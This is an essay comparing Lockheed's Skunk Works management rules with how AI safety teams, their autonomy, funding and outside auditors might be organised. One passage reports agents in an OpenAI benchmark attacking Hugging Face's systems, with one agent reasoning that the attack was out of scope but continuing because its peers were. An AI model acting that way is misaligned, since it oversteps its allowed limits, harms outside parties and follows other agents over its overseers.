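# Kelly Johnson's 14 Skunk Works rules as a template for an AI safety team

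## The fourteen rules and the team they might govern

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson (1910–1990) was an American aircraft designer who in 1943 founded the Skunk Works, a small, secret design group inside Lockheed. Its formal name was Advanced Development Projects. Under Johnson it built the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes, and under his successor, Ben Rich, it built the F-117, the first stealth aircraft. Johnson ran the group by fourteen short rules, which gave it wide freedom from Lockheed and from the military customers who paid for its work.

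Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety teams to test those models for danger, build safeguards and advise on release. Johnson's rules are appealing for such a team because the team is small compared with the company around it and has to find out whether a new model is dangerous before a release date that other people have chosen. But outsiders rely on the safety team's work when they judge whether a developer's models are safe, and Johnson wrote several of his rules to keep outsiders and their paperwork at a distance.

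### Johnson and the XP-80

When Johnson joined Lockheed, he challenged an outside test that had passed a faulty design, and the company listened. In the early 1930s Lockheed sent a model of its planned Electra airliner to the wind tunnel at the University of Michigan, where Johnson was a student. He thought the design was seriously unstable, but his professor, after consulting Lockheed's president, found the figures acceptable and the report left out Johnson's objections. Lockheed hired Johnson in 1933 at $83 a month, and almost the first thing he told his new employers was that their airplane was unstable and the report was wrong. They sent him back to the tunnel, where he found a fix on the seventy-second run. Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024) quotes the story at length from Johnson's 1985 autobiography.

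In 1943, amid reports of German jet fighters, the US Army's air arm asked Lockheed to build a prototype jet, the XP-80, around a British engine. Lockheed was already building about 28 airplanes a day. Robert Gross, Lockheed's head, told Johnson that he had few people or machines to spare and expected nothing to come of the contract, but let him go ahead. Johnson took engineers he trusted from other projects, bought out a small machine shop for its tools and set up his own purchasing department. The operation began under a circus tent. The stench from a plastics factory next door reminded the engineers of the "Skonk Works," a noxious still in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, and the name stuck.

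In *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Rich wrote that 23 engineers and 103 shop mechanics finished the prototype in 143 days. Johnson also gave 23 engineers, but the number of mechanics is less certain, since Rich put it at about thirty in *Skunk Works*, his 1994 book with Leo Janos. Sources also disagree on the deadline. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* implies 150 days. Johnson gives about 180, as does Ortensie in *75th Anniversary of the P-80*, an Air Force history. Rich's memoir gives ninety, but it also says the airplane was 37 days ahead of schedule, which fits only the 180-day deadline.

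The famous 143 days count only up to the XP-80's delivery. An engine accident on November 17 kept the plane on the ground, and the replacement engine did not arrive from England until December 29. The plane first flew on January 8, 1944, seven months after Johnson's start date.

The Army's conduct during those months matters as much for the later rules as Lockheed's. By Rich's account, only two officers were allowed to look inside the tent. But nine days after the go-ahead, a colonel and a major came to go over a mock-up, and Ortensie records inspections at the Burbank plant in July that led to only a few changes. Johnson remembered a group of six military people and two or three from Lockheed, approval the same night, and government-supplied guns, radio and wheels six days later. The formal contract followed in October, four months after work had begun. So the Army did check the work, but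 it did so early, sent few people, and let them decide on the spot.

None of this guaranteed a good airplane. Rich called the group's next two projects, a small transport and an experimental aircraft meant to take off vertically from a ship's deck, "absolute clunkers."

### The written rules

Much of what Johnson later wrote in the rules generalizes what he had got away with on the XP-80. FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, a copy of a page from Lockheed's website, traces the rules to that project and dates their formal adoption to the early 1950s. Rich says Johnson wrote them in a single night, half drunk, "forty years earlier," which would be about 1954 if Rich was counting from his book's publication. Sadki's blog post *Skunk Works* also gives 1954, but it takes the rules from Rich's book, so it isn't independent evidence for the date.

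The rules have no single authoritative text. According to *Kelly Johnson's Rules*, a page on the aviation history site Check-Six, the wording shifted over the years, and later sets often have "customer" where older ones have the military. In Lockheed's version of rule 1, the manager reports to a division president or higher. Rich's version instead gives the manager authority to make quick technical, financial and operational decisions. Rich's rule 10 also omits the advice to state in writing, in advance, which standards an aircraft will not meet and why. A safety team that copied Rich's text would lose both the reporting line and the written exceptions, and with them much of what lets outsiders see what the team is doing.

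Lockheed's fuller wording comes down to this:

| Rule | In paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | The manager has almost complete control of the program and reports to a division president or higher. |
| 2 | The customer and the contractor each run a project office that is strong but small. |
| 3 | Cut the number of people connected with the project severely, to between a tenth and a quarter of the usual number. |
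| 4 | Keep drawings, and the system for issuing them, simple enough that changes are easy. |
| 5 | Ask for very few reports, but keep thorough records of important work. |
| 6 | Review costs every month, including the expected cost to completion, and never spring an overrun on the customer. |
| 7 | The contractor takes more responsibility than usual for getting good bids from subcontractors. |
| 8 | Use the Skunk Works' own approved inspection system, leave more basic inspection to suppliers, and avoid inspecting twice. |
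| 9 | The contractor flight-tests its own aircraft in the early stages, or it soon loses the skill to design others. |
| 10 | Agree on specifications well before the contract, and state which military standards the aircraft will knowingly miss, and why. |
| 11 | The customer pays on time, so that the contractor need not keep borrowing. |
| 12 | The customer and the contractor trust each other and work together daily, which keeps correspondence down. |
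| 13 | Security measures strictly limit outsiders' access to the project and its people. |
| 14 | Pay rewards good work, whatever the number of people someone supervises. |

A fifteenth rule, which Skunk Works employees passed on only by word of mouth, was to avoid doing business with the Navy.

### Contractor's team, parent company, customer

The rules involve three parties. The contractor's team designs and builds the aircraft. Its parent company, Lockheed, lends the team people and floor space and carries the commercial risk. The customer, a military or intelligence body, pays for the aircraft and can refuse it.

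A team can adopt few of the rules alone. It can simplify its drawings and keep good records, but only the parent company can hand over control (rule 1) or change how it pays people (rule 14). The customer has to keep its own office small, ask for few reports, accept the contractor's inspections and test flights, and pay promptly. In his autobiography, Johnson credited the Skunk Works' achievements to authority from both its military customers and Lockheed, and complained that most companies wanted the benefits without delegating the authority.

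The customers who gave Johnson this freedom understood his design, had examined it hard and could have declined to pay for it. When he proposed the U-2, the Air Force turned it down as too optimistic. Trevor Gardner, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, then invited him to Washington, where a committee of scientists and engineers questioned him for three days on every aspect of the design, including stability, control, power plants and fuels. The CIA took the lead in funding the airplane only afterward.

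Rich also described what happened when the other two parties stopped cooperating. Around 1980 Lockheed moved Sea Shadow, an experimental stealth ship, from the Skunk Works to its shipbuilding division. The engineer Ugo Coty had been running the project with a team of six. The division assigned 85 administrators to it, and the Navy added 50 overseers, one of whom demanded to know where the paint locker was. Rich had lost the project and tells the story as the injured party, but the staffing figures illustrate what Johnson was trying to prevent.

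Of the three parties, only the customer lacks an obvious counterpart in AI. The safety team corresponds to the Skunk Works, and the developer to Lockheed. A developer pays for its own safety team and also sells the models that the team examines. The people who buy access to a model do not commission the danger tests, and the people a dangerous model might hurt may never have bought anything. The Army paid for the work on the XP-80, was competent to examine it, and was free to send it back. Nobody outside the AI developer is in that position.

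### What a safety team does in 2026

The safety policies that developers publish give a fair outline of an AI safety team's job. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The most common ones in the policies concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which the model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear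 weapons. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". It requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and during development once a model reaches Critical, even if no one plans to release it.

Someone then has to find out which side of the line a model falls on, which is hard because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In seven of the twelve policies, the developer commits to tests that bring out the model's full abilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the steps of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

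If a model crosses a threshold, the team works on safeguards. Some block misuse by users, and others protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for stopping deployment, and eight include conditions for stopping development. The safety team supplies evidence and a recommendation on whether to go ahead, and executives usually decide.

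By 2026, AI safety teams have to do more than test what a model does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September that every frontier lab has a team trying to understand what its own AI is doing, including through interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings rather than its answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that month that checking models for alignment (whether they stick to the goals their makers intended) was getting really hard and would need new techniques. Safety teams also have to worry about models used inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, noted that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue.

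Developers divide safety work among several groups and redraw the lines between them, so "the safety team" is a simplification. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed its models for catastrophic risks, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. People outside the company could not check for themselves which account was right, whereas the Army would have noticed if Gross had broken up Johnson's team in the summer of 1943, because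 it was expecting an airplane.

### Who checks a developer from outside

External overseers, who check a developer but are not employed by it, do part of the customer's job. They differ in what they examine and in whether the developer can refuse them.

Outside evaluators, such as METR, test models or safeguards that they did not build. They normally work by invitation, with whatever access the developer grants. The amount of evidence can also limit them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much to read that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents," as quoted by Axios.

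An auditor instead checks whether the developer's controls exist and work as the developer says they do. A developer with weak written controls could therefore pass an audit even if its model were dangerous. Auditors are about to become more common, since six developers have promised the White House that they will hire one by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord that sets no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

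Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have their own technical staff. They test models much as private evaluators do, mostly by agreement with the developer, but they can also draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that includes how they set their thresholds. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Axios's statement that AI companies are racing ahead with "no required oversight" is therefore too strong if it means that no law binds them. It is closer to the truth about the US federal government, which is keeping to self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'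 safety commitments*.

All of these bodies depend on what people inside the developer write down, hand over and let them see, and most of those people will be on the safety team. An auditor needs the thorough records that Johnson's rule 5 requires, but the strict limits on outsiders in rule 13 could keep the auditor out. A team with full autonomy, the freedom to act without asking permission, would also not necessarily have independence, the freedom from pressure by those whose work it judges. Each of the fourteen rules should therefore be judged on whether it helps such a team and whether it makes the developer harder to check.

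## The argument for copying the Skunk Works

An AI developer might reason about Johnson's rules as follows. The Skunk Works built extraordinary airplanes quickly and with few people, and Johnson wrote down how. A safety team also has to do hard technical work quickly and with few people, so the developer should give it the same freedom. That conclusion follows only if three premises are true:

1. The rules caused the Skunk Works' results.
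2. A safety team's work is enough like building a prototype aircraft for the same rules to help.
3. The freedom that the rules grant removes only wasteful checks.

Nobody seems to have published a rule-by-rule comparison of the Skunk Works and an AI safety team, so the mapping here is this report's own. The closest texts are *Skunk Works to Kmart Innovation*, which translates all fourteen rules for a retailer's innovation team, and *On the referendum #31*, a blog post that connects AI safety with government procurement and the management of large technical projects. The Kmart document warns that most translations fail because people soften each rule until it describes what the company was already doing.

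### The Skunk Works' own record

The best evidence for the rules is that the Skunk Works succeeded repeatedly, with very different aircraft. When officials in Washington asked why Lockheed could build twenty U-2s for about $22 million and fly the first within eight months, a general answered for Johnson that he had "proven it three times already." According to Good Science Project, the Skunk Works shipped the first U-2 to its Nevada test site less than nine months after getting the contract. It returned about $2 million and built six extra airplanes from leftover spare parts. A group of 75 people designed the Blackbirds, a family of spy planes that includes the SR-71, which cruised at more than three times the speed of sound and needed new fuels, sealants and paints.

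Johnson's exceptional ability as an engineer could explain all this. Rich once told him that a shock wave would hit an aircraft's tail, and Johnson immediately replied that the temperature there would be 600 degrees. Rich then spent two hours with a calculator and got 614 degrees.

The F-117 is harder to credit to Johnson, because the stealth work began after he retired in 1975. The idea came from Denys Overholser, a 36-year-old mathematician at the Skunk Works, who had found a Russian paper with a method for calculating how much radar energy an aircraft's surfaces would reflect. Johnson, by then a consultant, called the calculations "theoretical claptrap" and lost a 25-cent bet to Rich when a wooden model confirmed them. Good Science Project takes the episode as strong evidence that giving authority to a bright person mattered more than Johnson's genius.

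The F-117 is the best example of the rules working without Johnson, but it supports them less than it first appears to, because they worked alongside outside inspection and Rich lacked the freedom Johnson had. An independent team of government engineers came to Burbank to inspect the entire program. Rich complained that no customer had ever supervised the Skunk Works so closely, and he took the visit as an insult, although the inspectors had only praise. Lockheed's executives also insisted on a review procedure that would reveal any delay immediately.

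The rest of the record comes mostly from insiders. Johnson and Rich had an incentive to credit their own methods, and few outsiders could contradict them, since most of Johnson's technical reports were still classified when Rich wrote a tribute to him after his death in 1990. Rich says Johnson several times gave development contracts back to the Pentagon when early work suggested the aircraft would not be effective. Returning them was honest, but it also kept some likely failures out of the record.

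When a copy of the Skunk Works did badly, as with the Army's Cheyenne helicopter, Johnson concluded that the people involved had not really followed his method. He may have been right, but if every success is credited to the rules and every failure is blamed on someone breaking them, no result can count as evidence against the rules. Projects that outsiders reviewed afterward are a fairer test.

### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

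In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, began replacing a few large, expensive missions with many small ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper." He moved work to private industry and minimized government oversight, according to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). Goldin was betting, much as Johnson had, that teams with more responsibility and fewer overseers would do better work for less money, though he was not copying Johnson's rules.

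The savings could be large. One early mission, a rendezvous with an asteroid, had a promised cost of just over $122 million (NASA, 2023). The spacecraft for Mars Observer, a conventional mission launched in 1992, had cost $479 million to develop.

The success rate of the cheap missions depends on which ones are counted. According to Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000), Goldin told senators in April 2000 that NASA had launched 146 payloads in eight years and that all but ten missions had succeeded. That figure covers everything NASA launched. In NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), a team of 42 senior staff put the success rate at about two in three for the missions that had clearly explored the limits of the new approach.

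Two of the failures happened within three months of each other in 1999. Lockheed Martin had given Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators data in English units instead of metric, and the spacecraft flew into the Martian atmosphere instead of going into orbit. The error had caused odd readings on the way from Earth, but nobody investigated them far enough to find the cause.

Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its legs gave a false signal of touchdown as they unfolded, which shut off the engines while it was still in the air. A ground test could have exposed the fault, but a design error had left the touchdown sensors incorrectly wired, and the engineers did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) said that oversight, testing and independent analysis prevent such mistakes, and that Mars Climate Orbiter had too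 little of all three.

The budget makes these failures harder to interpret. Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997, cost about $200 million to develop. The 1998 Mars project had to deliver both an orbiter and a lander, with about three times as much science, for about $190 million. The reviewers judged that it needed at least 30 percent more money.

NASA had also cut its own workforce by 24 percent between 1993 and 1999, while the number of its projects tripled. A defender of light supervision can therefore argue that NASA gave these missions too few resources, and that Pathfinder, which had an experienced manager and enough slack in its budget, shows what the approach can do.

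Pathfinder's manager, Tony Spear, made roughly that defense. Goldin had asked him to study how the policy was working, and Spear wrote in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that none of the hundreds of people interviewed wanted to go back to the earlier approach. But he called the failure rate too high and blamed most failures on poor communication and on mistakes in engineering and management. He also kept independent reviews among his own rules for such projects.

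Some later writers have been more sympathetic to the policy. A study of 31 low-cost missions, described in *strategy+business*, faults NASA for applying the policy inconsistently. Dillon and Madsen (2015) ask in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* whether NASA overreacted to the losses.

### X-33 and DarkStar

The Skunk Works had two lightly supervised projects fail in the 1990s. One was the X-33, a half-scale test vehicle for a reusable spaceplane that might have replaced the space shuttle. Brown (2001) names the Skunk Works as the contractor. NASA fixed its contribution at $912.4 million and let Lockheed Martin lead the program.

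NASA also oversaw the X-33 differently from a traditional contract, on which it would have sent people to check the work against the specifications. It relied mainly on "insight" from its own staff, who worked alongside Lockheed's, according to *Space Transportation* (1999), a review by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. That is close to the daily cooperation in Johnson's rule 12, and NASA did get news quickly. When layers of a fuel tank separated in December 1998, it knew the next day.

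NASA's staff could not make Lockheed Martin fix a problem they knew about. In November 1999 one of the light composite tanks failed in a ground test. Li (2001) told Congress in *Space Transportation* that some NASA and Lockheed staff with experience of composites had raised concerns about the design. Because industry led the program, Lockheed Martin did not have to respond, and it did not ask NASA for more help.

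The planned first flight eventually slipped from March 1999 to October 2003. According to SpaceNews, NASA refused in early 2001 to give the program more money, which had been Lockheed Martin's last hope of flying the vehicle.

Closer supervision might not have saved the X-33. Spaceflight Now reported that investigators found composite technology was not mature enough for such a tank. No inspector could have changed that, but NASA might have learned it sooner if Lockheed had been required to answer the doubts about the design.

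The other failure was DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ordered it from the Skunk Works in June 1994 without a competition, waived almost all the usual purchasing rules, and ran the program from a small office. DarkStar first flew in March 1996 and crashed on takeoff on its second flight, in April.

According to FAS, the direct cause was incorrect modeling of the drone's aerodynamics. Drezner, Sommer and Leonard (1999) looked for the reasons behind it in *Innovative Management in the DARPA High Altitude Endurance Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Program*, a study for DARPA by the policy institute RAND. They found that the Skunk Works had pushed an already short schedule even harder and had too little aerodynamic data. Results from the first flight had differed from the model's predictions, but the people in charge still misjudged the risk. They also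 relied too much on prior experience, a natural mistake for a group with the Skunk Works' history.

DarkStar's development cost to the government had risen 44 percent by August 1998. The second aircraft first flew 26 months after the crash and made five flights, totaling six hours, before the Pentagon ended the program in January 1999.

The same program also produced a success. Global Hawk, a more conventional drone built by Teledyne Ryan, had the same waivers and the same 44 percent cost growth as the Skunk Works' failed drone. But *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002) reports that it flew for 737 hours during the trials and came close to its performance goals. Drezner and colleagues still considered the approach an effective alternative to normal purchasing, provided that it had high-quality staff and steady support from senior officials. Three years later, RAND's summary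 of the flight tests said that the precise effect of the approach "remains the subject of debate."

On this evidence the rules probably helped the Skunk Works, but they were not enough alone. They seem to need adequate funding, a manager who understands the technology and a customer who can judge the result. The failures are also a warning for a safety team, because in each case somebody had evidence of trouble and the project could go ahead without anyone resolving it. The orbiter's navigators had seen odd readings, engineers had questioned the X-33's tank, and DarkStar's first flight had contradicted the model.

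### An airplane that flies and a model that is safe

Even if the rules caused much of the Skunk Works' success, they would help a safety team only if its work resembled building a prototype. It does in some ways, since both kinds of team face problems that nobody has solved before and have to change their methods as they learn. Johnson said there was no one good way to build all airplanes, and the same is surely true of testing AI models.

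A flight can show the customer whether a U-2 reaches 70,000 feet. The first U-2 left the ground by accident during a taxi test, so nobody needed a report to learn that it could fly. But no single demonstration can establish that an AI model is safe, because safety means that certain things will not happen, whatever people ask the model to do.

A test that finds no failures can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 100,000. A team that tests 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.905. If the public then has ten million conversations with the model, about a hundred will go wrong. The team would have to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure beforehand.

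Testers can do better than random sampling by concentrating on the requests most likely to cause trouble. But then the result depends on how well they guess which requests those are, and someone who wants dangerous help can keep rephrasing the request until something works.

Failures can also be hard to notice or explain. Mars Polar Lander could not send data during its descent, and NASA's reviewers called this a major mistake because engineers could learn so little from the loss. Similarly, if a developer's model helped someone make a weapon, the developer might never find out, let alone learn which conversation had mattered.

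Still, some AI safeguards can be checked too, because they produce numbers that an outsider can verify. A team can measure how often a filter blocks a fixed set of dangerous requests, and how often it blocks harmless ones by mistake. It can also hire people to try to steal the model's weights. Checks can also miss defects in airplanes. The Electra had passed its wind-tunnel review before Johnson fixed its instability, and DarkStar completed one flight before it crashed.

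Stealth is an especially close parallel because it is also a claim that something will not happen. Nobody can tell by looking at an airplane that radar will miss it. The Skunk Works had two separate reasons to believe its design would work. Overholser's program calculated the reflection from each flat surface and added up the results. The team then put a wooden model in front of a radar, and the measured reflection agreed with the calculation.

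A safety team can measure a model's behavior, but it has no theory for predicting from the model's weights how the model will respond to a request that nobody has tried. Interpretability research may eventually supply one, but Hubinger's remark that checking models for alignment is getting really hard suggests that it hasn't yet.

The consequences of failure differ too. Prototype builders expect some designs to fail. NASA spread its risk over many cheap missions so that it could tolerate losing some, and Spear thought that failure on a difficult and worthwhile mission could be honorable.

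Johnson's advice was to "tailor the systems to the degree of risk," and safety research carries less risk than release decisions. If a promising interpretability method doesn't work, the team loses a few months, whereas a wrong release decision can harm people who had no say in it. The comparison with prototypes therefore works well for safety research and for building safeguards, but badly for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

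### Wasteful checks and useful ones

Some checks waste time. The Skunk Works' original JetStar, a small jet transport, took 55 engineers eight months, and six visitors came to inspect the mock-up. The Navy later ordered a modified version that was only a little more complicated. It took 27 months, and the Navy sent 300 people to a similar inspection. Rich thought the size of the crowd was one hint of why it took so long. Fewer checkers also seem to have done no harm in Johnson's overhaul of the Agena-D launch vehicle.

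It is hard to know in advance which checks are wasteful. DARPA waived the usual rules for DarkStar and Global Hawk, which eliminated a lot of complex reporting and auditing, and Drezner and colleagues credit this with lower overhead costs and faster decisions. But the waiver also covered the Pentagon's standard engineering procedures, and Teledyne Ryan apparently did not adopt equivalents until late in Global Hawk's development. RAND's researchers found so little documentation that they could not tell exactly when certain problems had arisen, and they doubted that the managers could have known the status of each part of the program at the time.

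The X-33 program shows that a check may also need a means of enforcement. NASA asked Lockheed Martin several times to improve its work on making the vehicle's systems fit together, then said it would withhold $500,000 from later payments. GAO reports that Lockheed Martin then created a senior engineering position to deal with the problem. The staff who worried about the fuel tank had no similar way to apply pressure.

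After the Mars failures, NASA found a way to add checks without returning to its old habits. Before launching a mission on an unmanned rocket, it brought in a "red team" of respected experts from outside the NASA center in charge. They examined how the project had handled risk and sometimes required more tests. NASA reported in December 2000 that every mission since the Mars failures had met its objectives. One good year is weak evidence that the red teams worked, but the arrangement let project teams keep running their own missions while outsiders looked for what they had missed.

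### Autonomy and independence

The third premise is tempting partly because "freedom" can mean either autonomy (not having to ask permission) or independence (not being under pressure). Johnson needed a lot of autonomy but little independence, because he was building the airplane and the customer would judge it. A safety team has to judge its own employer's product, so it needs both.

Working outside the company does not guarantee independence either, as the university professor who passed the unstable Electra showed.

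Imagine two safety teams at rival developers. Each has thirty people, its own budget and a leader who can order any test. Product managers cannot give orders to either team. Auditors can read the first team's records, interview its staff and watch its tests. The second team shows outsiders only its conclusions.

Two weeks before a planned release, both teams find that, under their usual scoring method, the new model crosses the threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon. Someone on the second team suggests counting an answer as dangerous only if it is complete enough to follow without other sources. There is a reasonable argument for this, and everyone knows what a delay would cost their employer. The team adopts the new method, and the model falls below the threshold. The developer announces that the model passed, which is true under the new method, but nobody outside can see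 that the method changed after the result came in.

Someone on the first team may make the same suggestion, and the team may accept it. But an auditor will be able to see when the team made the change and ask why, so the team needs a reason that would convince somebody with no stake in the release date. If an executive presses for the easier scoring, the team's leader can answer that the auditors would find out.

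The second team has more autonomy because it answers to nobody outside the company, but it has less independence because nothing offsets the company's pressure. Removing the product managers helped both teams, but removing the auditors as well made it easier for the second team to fool itself.

Audits take time that a small team may not be able to spare, and people who expect an audit may write down only what will look good. Something similar happened at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed NASA's Mars missions. The laboratory tried to present a positive image to NASA headquarters, its customer, instead of a rigorous account of the risks, and headquarters took this as agreement with its plans. NASA's reviewers called for franker communication and for senior managers willing to hear about problems, without suggesting that headquarters end its oversight.

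### Builder, inspector or customer's office

The amount of freedom a safety team should have also depends on which job it is doing. When it builds a safeguard, such as a filter for dangerous requests, it is much like the Skunk Works. When it tests a model that its colleagues trained, it is an inspector. When it advises executives on whether to release the model, it is closest to the customer's project office, although the Army could refuse an airplane and a safety team can usually only recommend against a release.

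The same rule can help in one of these roles and do harm in another. Rules 3 and 9 show how:

| The team's role | Rule 3: use very few people | Rule 9: the builder does the early testing |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of safeguards | Everyone can understand the whole safeguard and change it quickly. | The team tries to break its own filter and learns from what gets through. |
| Inspector of models | The team may lack the people to look for every serious danger. | The colleagues who trained the model test it first, and the team may come in too late. |
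| Customer's office | A few people can decide quickly, if they are able to judge the evidence. | The team has to rely on early results from people who want the model released. |

A developer that told its safety team to "follow rule 9" would be giving it one of three different instructions, depending on the team's work. For example, a team building a filter would have to start testing it, but a team inspecting a model would have to let someone else test it first.

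The risk is greatest when one team builds a filter, tests it, and then recommends releasing a model because the filter passed. Johnson's rules never gave the Skunk Works that much power. It could design the U-2 and make the first flights, but the customer decided whether to accept the airplane.

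## Delegated control, funding and the reporting line

Rule 1 gives one manager almost complete control of a program and has that manager report high up in the company. The manager needs money to use that control, and rules 6 and 11 address this by requiring monthly cost reviews and prompt payment.

For a safety team, "control" could mean a budget, computing power, hiring decisions, access to unreleased models, the right to publish findings, or the power to delay a release. Executives can grant some of these and keep the rest. The White House accord requires an empowered internal team, but a team could be free to run any test and still have no power to delay the release of a model that failed.

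### Johnson's warning about Northrop

In the early 1970s, shortly before Johnson retired, the aircraft maker Northrop tried to hire Rich. Johnson told him not to believe the offer and said he would bet his ranch against Northrop starting its own Skunk Works. Good Science Project quotes his explanation from Rich's book that "most managements don't trust the idea of an independent operation," especially one whose secrecy keeps them uninformed. He predicted that Rich would report to a dozen managers who would watch him constantly. Rich stayed at Lockheed, and Northrop's group reportedly turned out much as Johnson had predicted.

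Johnson had a reason to exaggerate, since he was about to lose one of his best people. Northrop also beat Lockheed in 1981 for the contract to build the B-2 stealth bomber, however much freedom its engineers had. But Johnson was probably right about why executives hold on to control. An unsupervised aircraft group could waste Lockheed's money and embarrass it. An AI developer's executives have a stronger reason to keep control, because a safety team with real power could hold back the product whose revenue pays everyone's salary.

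Even at Lockheed, Johnson's freedom depended on personal trust. In 1938 the British wanted at least 200 Hudson patrol planes but hesitated to take a 28-year-old's word on technical matters, so Courtlandt Gross, Robert's brother, had to assure them that the aircraft would meet Johnson's specifications. Later executives put up with Johnson's independence because he was a legend who kept turning down the company's top job. They had less patience with Rich, who inherited the same rule 1. A developer that copies the rule should therefore write down exactly what the manager controls, or the arrangement may end when the executive who agreed to it leaves.

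### What developers grant

Developers grant access to unreleased models most readily, because nobody can test a model without using it. METR compared twelve safety policies and found that nine included commitments on when to test, typically during training and both before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review before the company deploys a model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

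The policies are vaguer about money and people. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure that the safety commitments got sufficient resources, but it gave no amount. It is usually senior leaders who order large transfers of staff. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Because this was the chief executive's decision, he could also reverse it.

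Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers publishing risk reports, redacting them and having outsiders review them. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trustees elect a majority of the company's board and do not work for the chief executive.

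Senior executives hold the power to delay a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, and had to share the evidence with the board and the Trust before deploying the model. Neither policy let the people who ran the tests hold back a model on their own.

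### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the most specific promise of computing power, and it went badly. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, led the team.

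In December 2023 the team showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers could outperform the weaker one, which gave some hope that people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

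The promise was badly worded, and *Fortune* reported that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year or one amount spread over four years. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If that total had doubled every year, the promised share would have fallen from 20 percent to 10 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

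A high reporting line didn't protect the team either. Sutskever, one of its leaders, sat on OpenAI's board, which gave the team better access than rule 1 requires. In November 2023, he and three other directors fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Outsiders can't tell how much this had to do with the refused requests, since chips were scarce and every group wanted them. But the team's access to the top had depended on one person's standing, as Johnson's had.

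OpenAI has kept reorganizing its safety work since then. It moved the team's remaining members into other research groups, and in October 2024 it closed a separate team that advised on readiness for more advanced AI. It also set up a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The merger of safety with research followed in July, and the disputed report about the preparedness team came after that. Even a manager with full control cannot run a four-year program if the team may not exist next year.

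### Money on time and no surprises

On the U-2, the CIA paid Johnson even more promptly than rule 11 requires. In February 1955, before the formal contract was ready, it mailed a check for about $1.25 million to Johnson's home, according to the agency's history of the program.

Prompt funding protects a safety team's independence as well as its schedule. A contractor that is paid late has to borrow, but Lockheed's bankers did not care what its test flights showed. A safety team that has to keep asking for chips is worse off, because the executives who allocate computing power may care a great deal about the results of tests on their own model, and the team knows it.

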